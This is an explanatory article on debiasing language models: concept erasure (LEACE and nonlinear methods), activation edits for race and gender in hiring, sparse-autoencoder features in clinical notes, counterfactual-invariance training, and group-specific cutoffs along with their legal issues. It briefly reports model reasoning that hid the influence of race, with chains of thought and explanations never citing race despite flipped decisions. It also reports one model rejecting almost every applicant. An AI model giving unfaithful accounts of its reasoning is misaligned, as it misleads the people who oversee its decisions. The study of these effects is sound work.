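A linear classifier scores each activation with a weighted sum of its numbers. A group's average score therefore equals the score of its average activation, so two groups with the same average activation also have the same average score. Classifiers learn by minimizing a loss, which is a penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions. The usual losses are convex, so the average penalty for a group's varied scores is never lower than the penalty for giving every member the group's average score. If both groups have the same average activation, a linear classifier can't do better than giving every activation the same score.

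Conversely, if the averages differ, some weighted sum is higher on average in one group, and a classifier that relies slightly on that sum will do better than one that ignores the activations. In the two-number example, the midpoint edit moves both group averages to (1.5, 3), so no linear classifier trained in this way could tell the groups apart.

The guarantee covers only average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still help rank people by group after the averages are equal. For example, suppose three-quarters of group A score 1, the rest score −3, and everyone in group B scores 0. Both groups average zero, but a random member of A outranks a random member of B 75% of the time. This matters for employers who rank applicants by score.

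Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance they move. Its formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

where *x* is the activation and *μ* is the average over everyone. The formula first subtracts *μ*, then applies *W*, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated. *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. The result is the part of the activation that a linear classifier could use to predict the attribute, and LEACE subtracts it.

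With two groups, LEACE moves each activation along the difference between their averages. If the groups are the same size, and the two numbers in the example vary equally and independently within each group, LEACE also moves (2, 4) to (1.34, 3.12). If the second number varied twice as widely as the first, it would be a less reliable sign of group membership, so LEACE would give it less weight and move (2, 4) to about (1.42, 3.23).

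The LEACE paper tested the method on short biographies processed by BERT, an older language model from Google. A classifier used BERT's activations to predict each person's profession, and its accuracy differed between men and women. LEACE reduced a summary measure of these differences from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the classifier was retrained on the edited activations, the measure rose back to 0.158. One possible reason is that LEACE made the average activations for men and women equal across all the biographies, but not within each profession.

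Small edits also give better evidence about what a model uses. The researchers erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B. They had to edit one layer at a time because each edit changes the activations in the next layer. The model's average error at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model uses parts of speech. An earlier method that also stops linear classifiers from detecting parts of speech raised the error to 3.24, probably because it removed more unrelated information. With that method alone, the researchers would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

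### Anti-bias prompts fail in realistic hiring tests

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared anti-bias instructions with edits to the model's activations. They took real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity.

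In simple prompts, these instructions seemed to work. The four open-weight models, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3, had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta.

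Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that test because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone.) Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for some individual instructions. An employer who checked a prompt and found no bias could therefore introduce it later by adding a paragraph about the company.

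All the significant gaps favored Black and female candidates, as Wang and colleagues also found across 29 models. Karvonen and Marks wondered whether Meta's careers page had caused this, since it says the company needs many different voices. But the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted everything related to diversity.

They also searched the models' chains of thought for references to race or gender and found none, including in Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning about 63 résumés for which changing the name and pronouns had flipped the decision. In one case, the model interviewed "Tamika Williams" because her long experience outweighed a poorly formatted résumé and a career spent in government. It rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumé was otherwise identical, partly because of the formatting and the government career. Some of the 63 flips may have been chance, but not all of them, because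 the model interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often in this test. Arcuschin and colleagues later found that the same model did sometimes mention such attributes in other tasks.

### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks then applied the midpoint edit to the four open-weight models. They found the directions using short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which a language model had written for an earlier study. They used separate data to test whether the directions would also work on real résumés and long company descriptions.

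At each layer, they averaged the activations over every position in the text and computed the difference between the groups. They divided each entry of the difference by how much that entry varied, to keep a few very large entries from dominating. They then moved every activation to the midpoint for race and the midpoint for gender, at every layer and position. Because of the division, their directions differ slightly from the plain difference between averages, so the edit doesn't make the group averages exactly equal and the LEACE guarantee doesn't apply.

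It still worked well on decisions. The gaps by race and gender fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point.

The edit also worked when the résumé had no name. The researchers instead added membership in the alumni technology network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored graduates of the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the gap. A college also signals prestige and location, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. But the researchers had learned the race direction from other cues, in texts unrelated to these colleges, so the edit's effect is good evidence that race was part of the reason. Yan and colleagues' removal experiment on film recommendations relied on similar reasoning.

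The table shows how the edit affected the models' scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and the share of applicants they accepted in the realistic hiring test.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
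| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Exam scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The Gemma-3 models were the most sensitive. In early tests, fully projecting out the directions left them unable to give valid answers, while Gemma-2 and Mistral still could. Gemma-3's activations are unusually large, which may explain why setting them to zero along those directions was so damaging.

Karvonen and Marks say that acceptance rates changed mainly because the edits corrected bias. That is plausible for Mistral, but the change in Gemma-3 12B looks too large to explain this way. If a model accepts one group 12 points more often than another group of the same size, raising the lower rate to match increases the overall rate by 6 points. Closing gaps of that size for both race and gender would increase it by at most 12 points. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made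 the model more lenient in general. An employer would need to adjust for this. The researchers also didn't test whether the edited models still chose the best-qualified applicants.

The researchers tested the edit only on open-weight models, because outsiders can't change the activations of GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. The companies that run those models could, but these experiments don't show how well the edit would work on them. The experiments also covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women, and the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

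### A race edit that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit students or hire applicants from short profiles that included a name. Instructions not to discriminate often made their decisions worse. One instruction more than doubled Gemma's bias in hiring and caused Llama to accept nearly everyone.

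Nguyen and Tan looked for race in a subspace, a set of directions. They trained the subspace so that copying one applicant's values in it to another applicant would change the decision the same way as swapping their names. For Gemma, the best subspace used 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions and matched the effect of swapping names up to 85% of the time. They then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races.

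The bias score compares decisions about four applicants with the same qualifications but names that suggest different races. The score is 0 if the model always treats all four alike, and 50 if it always accepts two and rejects two. The table shows the effect of the averaging on Gemma.

| Where they learned the subspace | Where they used it | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
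| Admissions | Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 points |
| Hiring | Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 points |
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 points |
| Admissions, in sentences | Admissions, in a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 points |
| Admissions, race implied by name | Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 points |

The first two rows show reductions of 57% and 38%. In admissions, the edit overshot slightly. Gemma accepted white applicants about 12 percentage points more often than Black applicants before the edit, and Black applicants about 5 points more often after it.

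The other rows are less encouraging than their bias scores suggest. When the profile was a bulleted list, the edited model rejected almost everyone, so its decisions could differ little by race. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation reduced bias about as much as averaging the race subspace. Deleting random directions reduced bias to 4.0, and even the successful transfer from admissions to hiring did only a little better. For Llama, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring, and none of the transfers worked.

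Several differences might explain why Karvonen and Marks got better results. Their models were 4 to 13 times as large, and larger models may represent race more consistently. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and position, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last position. Nguyen and Tan also trained their subspace to reproduce particular decisions, so it may have captured details of one prompt's format. Karvonen and Marks instead used a difference between averages, which doesn't depend on any decision. Neither study tested these explanations separately, so an employer who changes the model or the type of prompt should test the edit again.

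### Editing features from sparse autoencoders

A direction for race may combine several concepts, some of which a model should be able to use. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to split activations into simpler parts. It learns thousands of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and can remove it by setting its value to zero.

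Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used this method on two Gemma 2 models. They looked for features that predicted a patient's race from hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

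Increasing this feature while a model read a patient's notes raised the share of patients judged likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients had little effect. The models' explanations of their judgments never gave race as a reason.

The researchers then tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. In a simple task, the models wrote descriptions of imaginary patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of these patients who were Black.

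| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The edit worked better than the instruction here, but it had almost no effect on more realistic tasks, in which the models judged a patient's risk of a condition from their notes or decided whether someone in pain should receive medication. Setting seven or nine race-related features to zero changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial difference in four of five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

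Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may represent race in a few features on simple tasks, but mix it with medical information on realistic notes. If so, removing every feature that carries racial information could also remove facts a doctor needs. They edited only one layer in the main tests, but editing five didn't help.

Tripathy and Buckmann had a similar problem with mortgage applications. They searched four layers of Gemma 3 for features that differed between Black and white applicants, and found none with a clear racial meaning. Yet adding the average difference between the groups had changed the model's decisions. Information about race may be spread thinly over many features, or their autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it. Sparse autoencoders can help researchers notice an association they hadn't thought to look for, but failing to find a race feature is weak evidence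 that race has no effect.

### Changing the model during training

Edits to activations have to be applied every time the model runs, but training can change the weights permanently. One approach, adversarial removal, trains a second network to predict the attribute from the model's activations, while training the model to make that network fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that the model can learn to make the second network fail without removing the information. By the end of training, that network did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the same activations could still predict the attribute much better than chance.

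A different approach trains a model to respond consistently to counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that differ only in an attribute such as race or gender. This targets the attribute's influence on the response rather than whether anyone can read the attribute from the model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing why ordinary training can increase this influence. The reward model, which scored answers during training, gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man. Training made Qwen3-4B more helpful, but it also made the model's answers differ more by race and gender.

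One of their remedies penalizes the difference between average scores for the two versions of a prompt. If the averages are *m* and *m*′, the penalty is

½(*m* − *m*′)²

But suppose the model gives a man and a woman identical advice, and the reward model scores everything one point higher when the user is a man. The average scores might be 6 and 5, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Training would push the model to change answers that were already equal. To avoid this, the researchers took the answers written for the man, changed words such as "he" to "she", and scored them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. They also did the reverse, so that identical advice receives identical scores.

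This version gave the best results on open-ended questions, according to three language models used as judges, and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. A simpler method, training the model to predict similar next words for both versions of the prompt, did well on yes-or-no tests but worse on open-ended questions. The model trained this way tended to insert short remarks about the person's race or gender, after which its answers to the two versions became more different.

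All four methods that Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. Before this stage of training, the researchers had fine-tuned the pretrained model on conversations that didn't refer to people. The resulting model treated groups almost equally but wasn't very helpful, and none of the methods combined that level of fairness with the helpfulness the model gained later.

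Researchers can also train a model for consistent activations instead of consistent answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two methods on prompts with irrelevant cues, such as a user's own opinion, and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safety training. Training on answers gave stronger protection against jailbreaks, although the researchers had expected training on activations to work better. Training on activations had the advantage of barely changing how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers didn't test either method on race or gender.

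Consistency is only desirable when the attribute shouldn't matter. Demir and colleagues therefore labeled each of their roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the two versions should get the same answer, different answers, or could reasonably get either. They applied their methods only to pairs that should get the same answer, and the model continued to adapt its answers when race or gender was relevant. They acknowledge that people can dispute these labels, and they decided not to release their scoring rules, to avoid presenting their own judgments as the correct ones.

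## Does erasing an attribute inside the model solve the problem?

Concept erasure, which removes an attribute's direction from a model's activations, may not stop the model from using the attribute. The rest of the activation may still reveal it, and later layers could use that information. Deleting race from a bank's data, an approach called fairness through unawareness, can fail in the same way because the remaining data can contain proxies for race.

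### What linear erasure misses

LEACE stops linear classifiers from predicting an attribute by making the groups' average activations equal. But two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one entry of the activation is +2 for half of group A, −2 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B. Both groups average 0, so LEACE does nothing. Yet a nonlinear classifier can identify the group every time by checking whether the entry is 0.

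Neural networks can easily discard a number's sign. Many contain units that pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If one such unit receives the number and another receives its negative, their outputs add up to the number's absolute value.

A linear model can sometimes recover the attribute without such units. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that, under certain assumptions, a linear model choosing between two options can't recover an erased attribute, but one choosing among more options sometimes can. Suppose a model scores three jobs as *x*, −*x* and 1, where *x* is the entry in the example, and recommends the job with the highest score. It always recommends the first or second job to members of group A and the third to members of group B. A language model's last step is similar, since it computes a linear score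 for every possible next token.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured how much LEACE misses, using photographs of faces and four image models. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 at detecting the erased attributes, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics guarantees. A developer who ran only that check would wrongly conclude that the attribute was gone.

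### The cost of nonlinear erasure

Researchers have tried to build methods that prevent every kind of classifier from recovering an erased attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier nonlinear methods on BERT's activations for biographies and tweets. Even after the best of these methods, a classifier could identify gender or race correctly 8 to 14 percentage points more often than by always guessing the larger group.

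Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to transform the activations. Each network reduces a statistic that is zero only when the activations and the attribute are independent. This brought the classifiers close to guessing, but it also removed some information about people's professions. The loss was smaller for Llama and DeepSeek models than for the older BERT and GPT-2, which suggests that it depends partly on how each model mixes gender with profession. In a test on tweets, the loss was larger when the sample was skewed, such as when 80% of happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of sad ones were in standard English.

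*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* used a different design that preserved more of the other information. One network compresses the activation, and a second rebuilds the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the compressed version doesn't have to include it, and a penalty applies if it does. On BERT's activations for biographies, this cut accuracy at identifying gender to about 56%, close to guessing, while a classifier could still identify the profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56% to 61%.

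The mathematical guarantee for this design assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. Gender and profession are not independent, so perfectly erasing one must also remove some information about the other.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much information can survive perfect erasure. Suppose an activation has eight equally likely states, four found only among women and four only among men. The state carries three bits of information, one of which is gender, so perfect erasure can keep at most two. It can reach this limit by merging each of the women's states with one of the men's. But the limit measures only how much information survives, not whether it is useful. A method could merge the state for experienced women with the state for inexperienced men and still keep two bits, but the result would be useless to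 an employer.

Nonlinear erasure is also hard to apply while a model writes. Most of these experiments edited one finished summary of a text and then trained a new classifier on it. In a test on reducing toxic text, the two-network design added only the difference between the toxic and non-toxic reconstructions, because small reconstruction errors can accumulate if the whole activation is replaced at every step. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as still largely open.

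### Does the leftover information affect decisions?

If a classifier can recover race after erasure, the activations still encode race, but the model may not use what is left. The bank deletes the race column before training its model, so the model can learn to use proxies. Researchers usually edit a language model after training, when its later layers have already learned to use the attribute in its original form. Without further training, those layers don't learn to use other traces of it.

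This may be why Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated hiring gaps with an edit that didn't even meet LEACE's linear guarantee. The protection is weaker if a developer trains the model further with the edit in place. In the LEACE experiment on biographies, most of the bias returned when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations. Leftover information also matters more for privacy, because someone who obtains the activations can train any classifier on them.

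The comparison with fairness through unawareness is therefore only partly right. Erasure can stop a trained model from using an attribute even when the attribute remains recoverable, but it can leave a difference between groups that doesn't depend on the attribute's representation.

### Which differences should an edit remove?

Suppose a model lowers an applicant's score by 0.4 if their CV has a career gap, and ignores their name. If 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap, women score lower on average by

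0.4 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.08

Whether erasing gender removes this difference depends on the texts used to find the direction. If researchers copy each woman's CV and change only the name to a man's, both versions have the same career history. Career gaps cancel out when the researchers subtract the averages, so the direction contains only the effect of the name. If they compare real women's CVs with real men's, the direction also includes career gaps.

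The table shows how LEACE would affect the scores if there were equal numbers of women and men, and if a name, when present, always revealed gender.

| Texts used to fit LEACE | Woman, gap | Woman, no gap | Man, gap | Man, no gap | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Swapped names | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Real CVs with names | −0.36 | +0.04 | −0.44 | −0.04 | 0 |
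| Real CVs without names | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |

With names present, LEACE closes the score gap between women and men by adding 0.04 to every woman's score and subtracting 0.04 from every man's. A woman and a man with identical careers now get different scores, even though the method is meant to make the model ignore gender. Without names, career gaps are the only sign of gender, so LEACE removes all information about them. Applicants no longer lose points for a career gap, but the employer loses any relevant information it contains.

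*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict is general. Suppose an attribute is associated with the outcome a model should predict, and the edited activations still predict that outcome linearly. Then the groups can't have equal average activations both overall and among members with the same outcome.

Using chest X-rays, the researchers tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, without losing the ability to detect a collapsed lung. About 88% of X-rays with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score at detecting collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73, while a version that removed only differences between patients with the same diagnosis lowered it only to 0.87. Among patients with the same diagnosis, other classifiers could still detect the tube about equally well after either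 edit, with scores of 0.77.

The choice of texts depends on which differences someone considers fair, which no one can calculate. An employer who thinks career gaps are relevant, and only wants applicants' names not to matter, should use texts with swapped names. Someone who thinks the gaps mostly reflect unequal childcare would object to the 0.08 difference, but ending the penalty for career gaps would address that objection more simply than erasing gender.

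Karvonen and Marks found their directions by comparing scenarios that differed only in race or gender, so their edit is like the one derived from swapped names. It would remove the effect of a career gap only to the extent that the gap made the model treat the applicant as a woman.

### Should a model represent race less or more?

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing race from a model's activations, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced it by making a model represent "black" as a race. These results are compatible if the bias had a different cause in each study.

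Karvonen and Marks's models favored Black candidates, while Nguyen and Tan's Gemma 2B favored white ones. Editing out race reduced the gap in both studies, so the representation of race seems to have caused it. In Sun and colleagues' word-pairing task, the problem seems to have been that the model didn't represent race, since the larger Llama model leaned slightly against the stereotype when names made race clear.

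If this explanation is right, removing race from those prompts with names should bring the model closer to an even split. Neither team tested this. The explanation also suggests that removing race could do harm if a model penalizes African American English only for sounding informal, because removal would leave the penalty in place and might disable a safeguard against it.

Some questions also require a model to treat groups differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognize when group differences matter, and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal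 treatment because it is simpler. Asking models to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results on ten models.

A similar separation could reconcile removal with awareness, with one step deciding whether an attribute matters to the request and another blocking it if it doesn't. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested such a system, which detects statements about the user's identity, judges whether they are relevant, and rewrites the request without the irrelevant ones. This reduced differences in performance between 18 identities by 57% to 89% on four tests. Instructing the model to ignore identity reduced the differences on three of the tests but increased them by 32% on the fourth. But such a system can remove only the cues it detects, and dialect or a long history of small hints would be harder to rewrite than "I'm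 a 70-year-old woman".

Developers may also be able to weaken an attribute without deleting it. *GGSS* (2026) steered models that process images and text away from race or gender. Moderate steering removed much of the bias, and the models could still report the attribute when asked, but at full strength they often could not.

### Correcting the outcomes instead

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged, record people's attributes openly, and use them to measure and correct its decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed doing this by adjusting the score each group needs to be accepted.

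Suppose that in each of two groups, a lender's scores for people who would repay a loan follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B, perhaps because people in group B have shorter credit histories. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 0, it approves 50% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 31% of those in group B. Lowering group B's cutoff to −0.5 raises that 31% to 50%.

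Under the standard Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. A stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval in every group. To meet it, a lender may have to choose at random between two cutoffs for some applicants. Neither standard requires groups to have equal overall approval rates, so a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy both, even if the groups repaid at different rates.

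The correction leads to more loans to people who would default. If these people have an average score of −1.5 in group B, lowering the cutoff increases the share of them who get loans from 7% to 16%. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear this cost, because the lender then has a reason to collect better information about group B.

This method needs only the scores, people's attributes and a record of what happened to those people, so an employer could apply it to a commercial model without access to its activations. But the record is often poor, since it leaves out the people who were rejected, and an employer's performance ratings may be biased. It is also unclear how to apply a cutoff to a list of films or a piece of advice.

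### Why blind corrections are inefficient

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticize methods that use a sensitive attribute during training to make outcomes more equal but hide it from the finished model. They argue that these methods either reconstruct the attribute from proxies or distribute the correction badly.

In Lipton and colleagues' main example, an employer has always hired on experience alone. Women in the data average 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tend to have longer hair. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to equalize men's and women's hiring rates without access to gender. It raised women's hiring rate from 26% to 105% of men's by rewarding long hair. The model rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted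 some long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected. Accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

Separate cutoffs for women and men avoid this. If an employer wants to hire a set number from each group, the most accurate rule is to hire the people in each group who are most likely to succeed. Any other rule that yields the same numbers must replace at least one of them with a less promising candidate from the same group. Blind methods also give developers a perverse incentive to add features that predict gender but have nothing to do with the job, because these features make the correction work better.

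The same criticism applies to LEACE when researchers fit it to real CVs. They use people's gender to find the edit, then apply the edit to applicants without supplying their gender. In the career-gap example, every woman gained 0.04 because her name made her gender certain. If the model had to guess gender from hobbies instead, a woman with hobbies more typical of men could lose points. The criticism doesn't apply to an edit based on swapped names, which aims only to stop the model from reacting to the name, not to equalize outcomes.

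### Legal and privacy objections

Openly using different cutoffs for different groups may be illegal. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether a language model's score for a CV counts as such a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also ruled against a city that threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic firefighters had qualified.

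Lipton and colleagues reply that hiding the attribute shouldn't make much legal difference when a model can reconstruct it. If other features reveal gender perfectly, a model that isn't given gender can follow exactly the same rule as one with a separate cutoff for each gender. They think the two models should be equally suspect under disparate treatment law. Their argument shows that it is inconsistent to allow one and prohibit the other, but a court could resolve this by prohibiting both.

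Measuring outcomes by group is easier to defend than using group membership to make decisions. An employer could compare several models or prompts before using any of them, then choose the one with the smallest gap between groups among those that predict performance equally well. Every applicant would then face the same rule. Lipton and colleagues note that designing a fair test in advance fits the *Ricci* ruling better than changing its results afterwards.

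Someone has to collect the sensitive information, which raises a privacy objection. An applicant may reasonably not want an employer to record their religion, even to check for discrimination. Employers can reduce the risk by making the question voluntary and keeping the answers from whoever makes the decision, but people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

Erasure doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because researchers usually need to label people by group to fit an edit. Artificial texts with swapped names are an exception, since they don't describe real people. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses people's online profile descriptions instead of labels. But a classifier could predict gender from these descriptions about 74% of the time on the programming site Stack Overflow, so using them still involves handling sensitive information.

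### What would an adequate test contain?

A test should start with counterfactual pairs in the setting where people will use the model, since Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding realistic details. The pairs should include several kinds of cue, such as names, dialect and memberships.

Testers need many matched pairs to detect a small gap. Suppose a model decides differently for the two applicants in 10% of pairs, and one group's acceptance rate is 2 percentage points higher. Testers would need about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. If they compared unrelated applicants instead, and the model accepted about half of them, they would need nearly 10,000 people in each group.

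Testers can't detect the career-gap effect with paired CVs, because both copies have the same career history. They also need to compare outcomes between real groups, both overall and among people who are equally qualified. A difference in outcomes doesn't prove discrimination, but it shows where to look for a cause.

To find out whether the model is using the attribute, testers should edit the model's representation of it and see whether the decisions change. They should learn the attribute's direction from one set of cues, test it on another, and keep the edit within the range of values the model normally produces. They should also compare the results with those of an equally large edit in a random direction. Probes alone would not be enough, because some of the associations they find may have little effect on what users receive. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found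 that models' internal estimates of users' expertise varied more between demographic groups than the reading level of the models' answers did. Tests of answers alone can therefore miss associations inside a model.

Testers who claim that an attribute has been erased should try to recover it with nonlinear classifiers on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also recommends testing separately within each group of people who have the same outcome, because an overall score can miss information about the attribute that remains within a group.

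Finally, testers need to check what else an edit has changed. Nguyen and Tan reduced Gemma 2B's bias score in hiring to zero by projecting out the race directions, but only because the model then rejected every applicant. Projecting out random directions had the same effect. Testers should report acceptance rates alongside any measure of bias, and check that the model still prefers better-qualified applicants. They should also test it on unrelated subjects and on questions where the right answer depends on the attribute, like the one about the draft.
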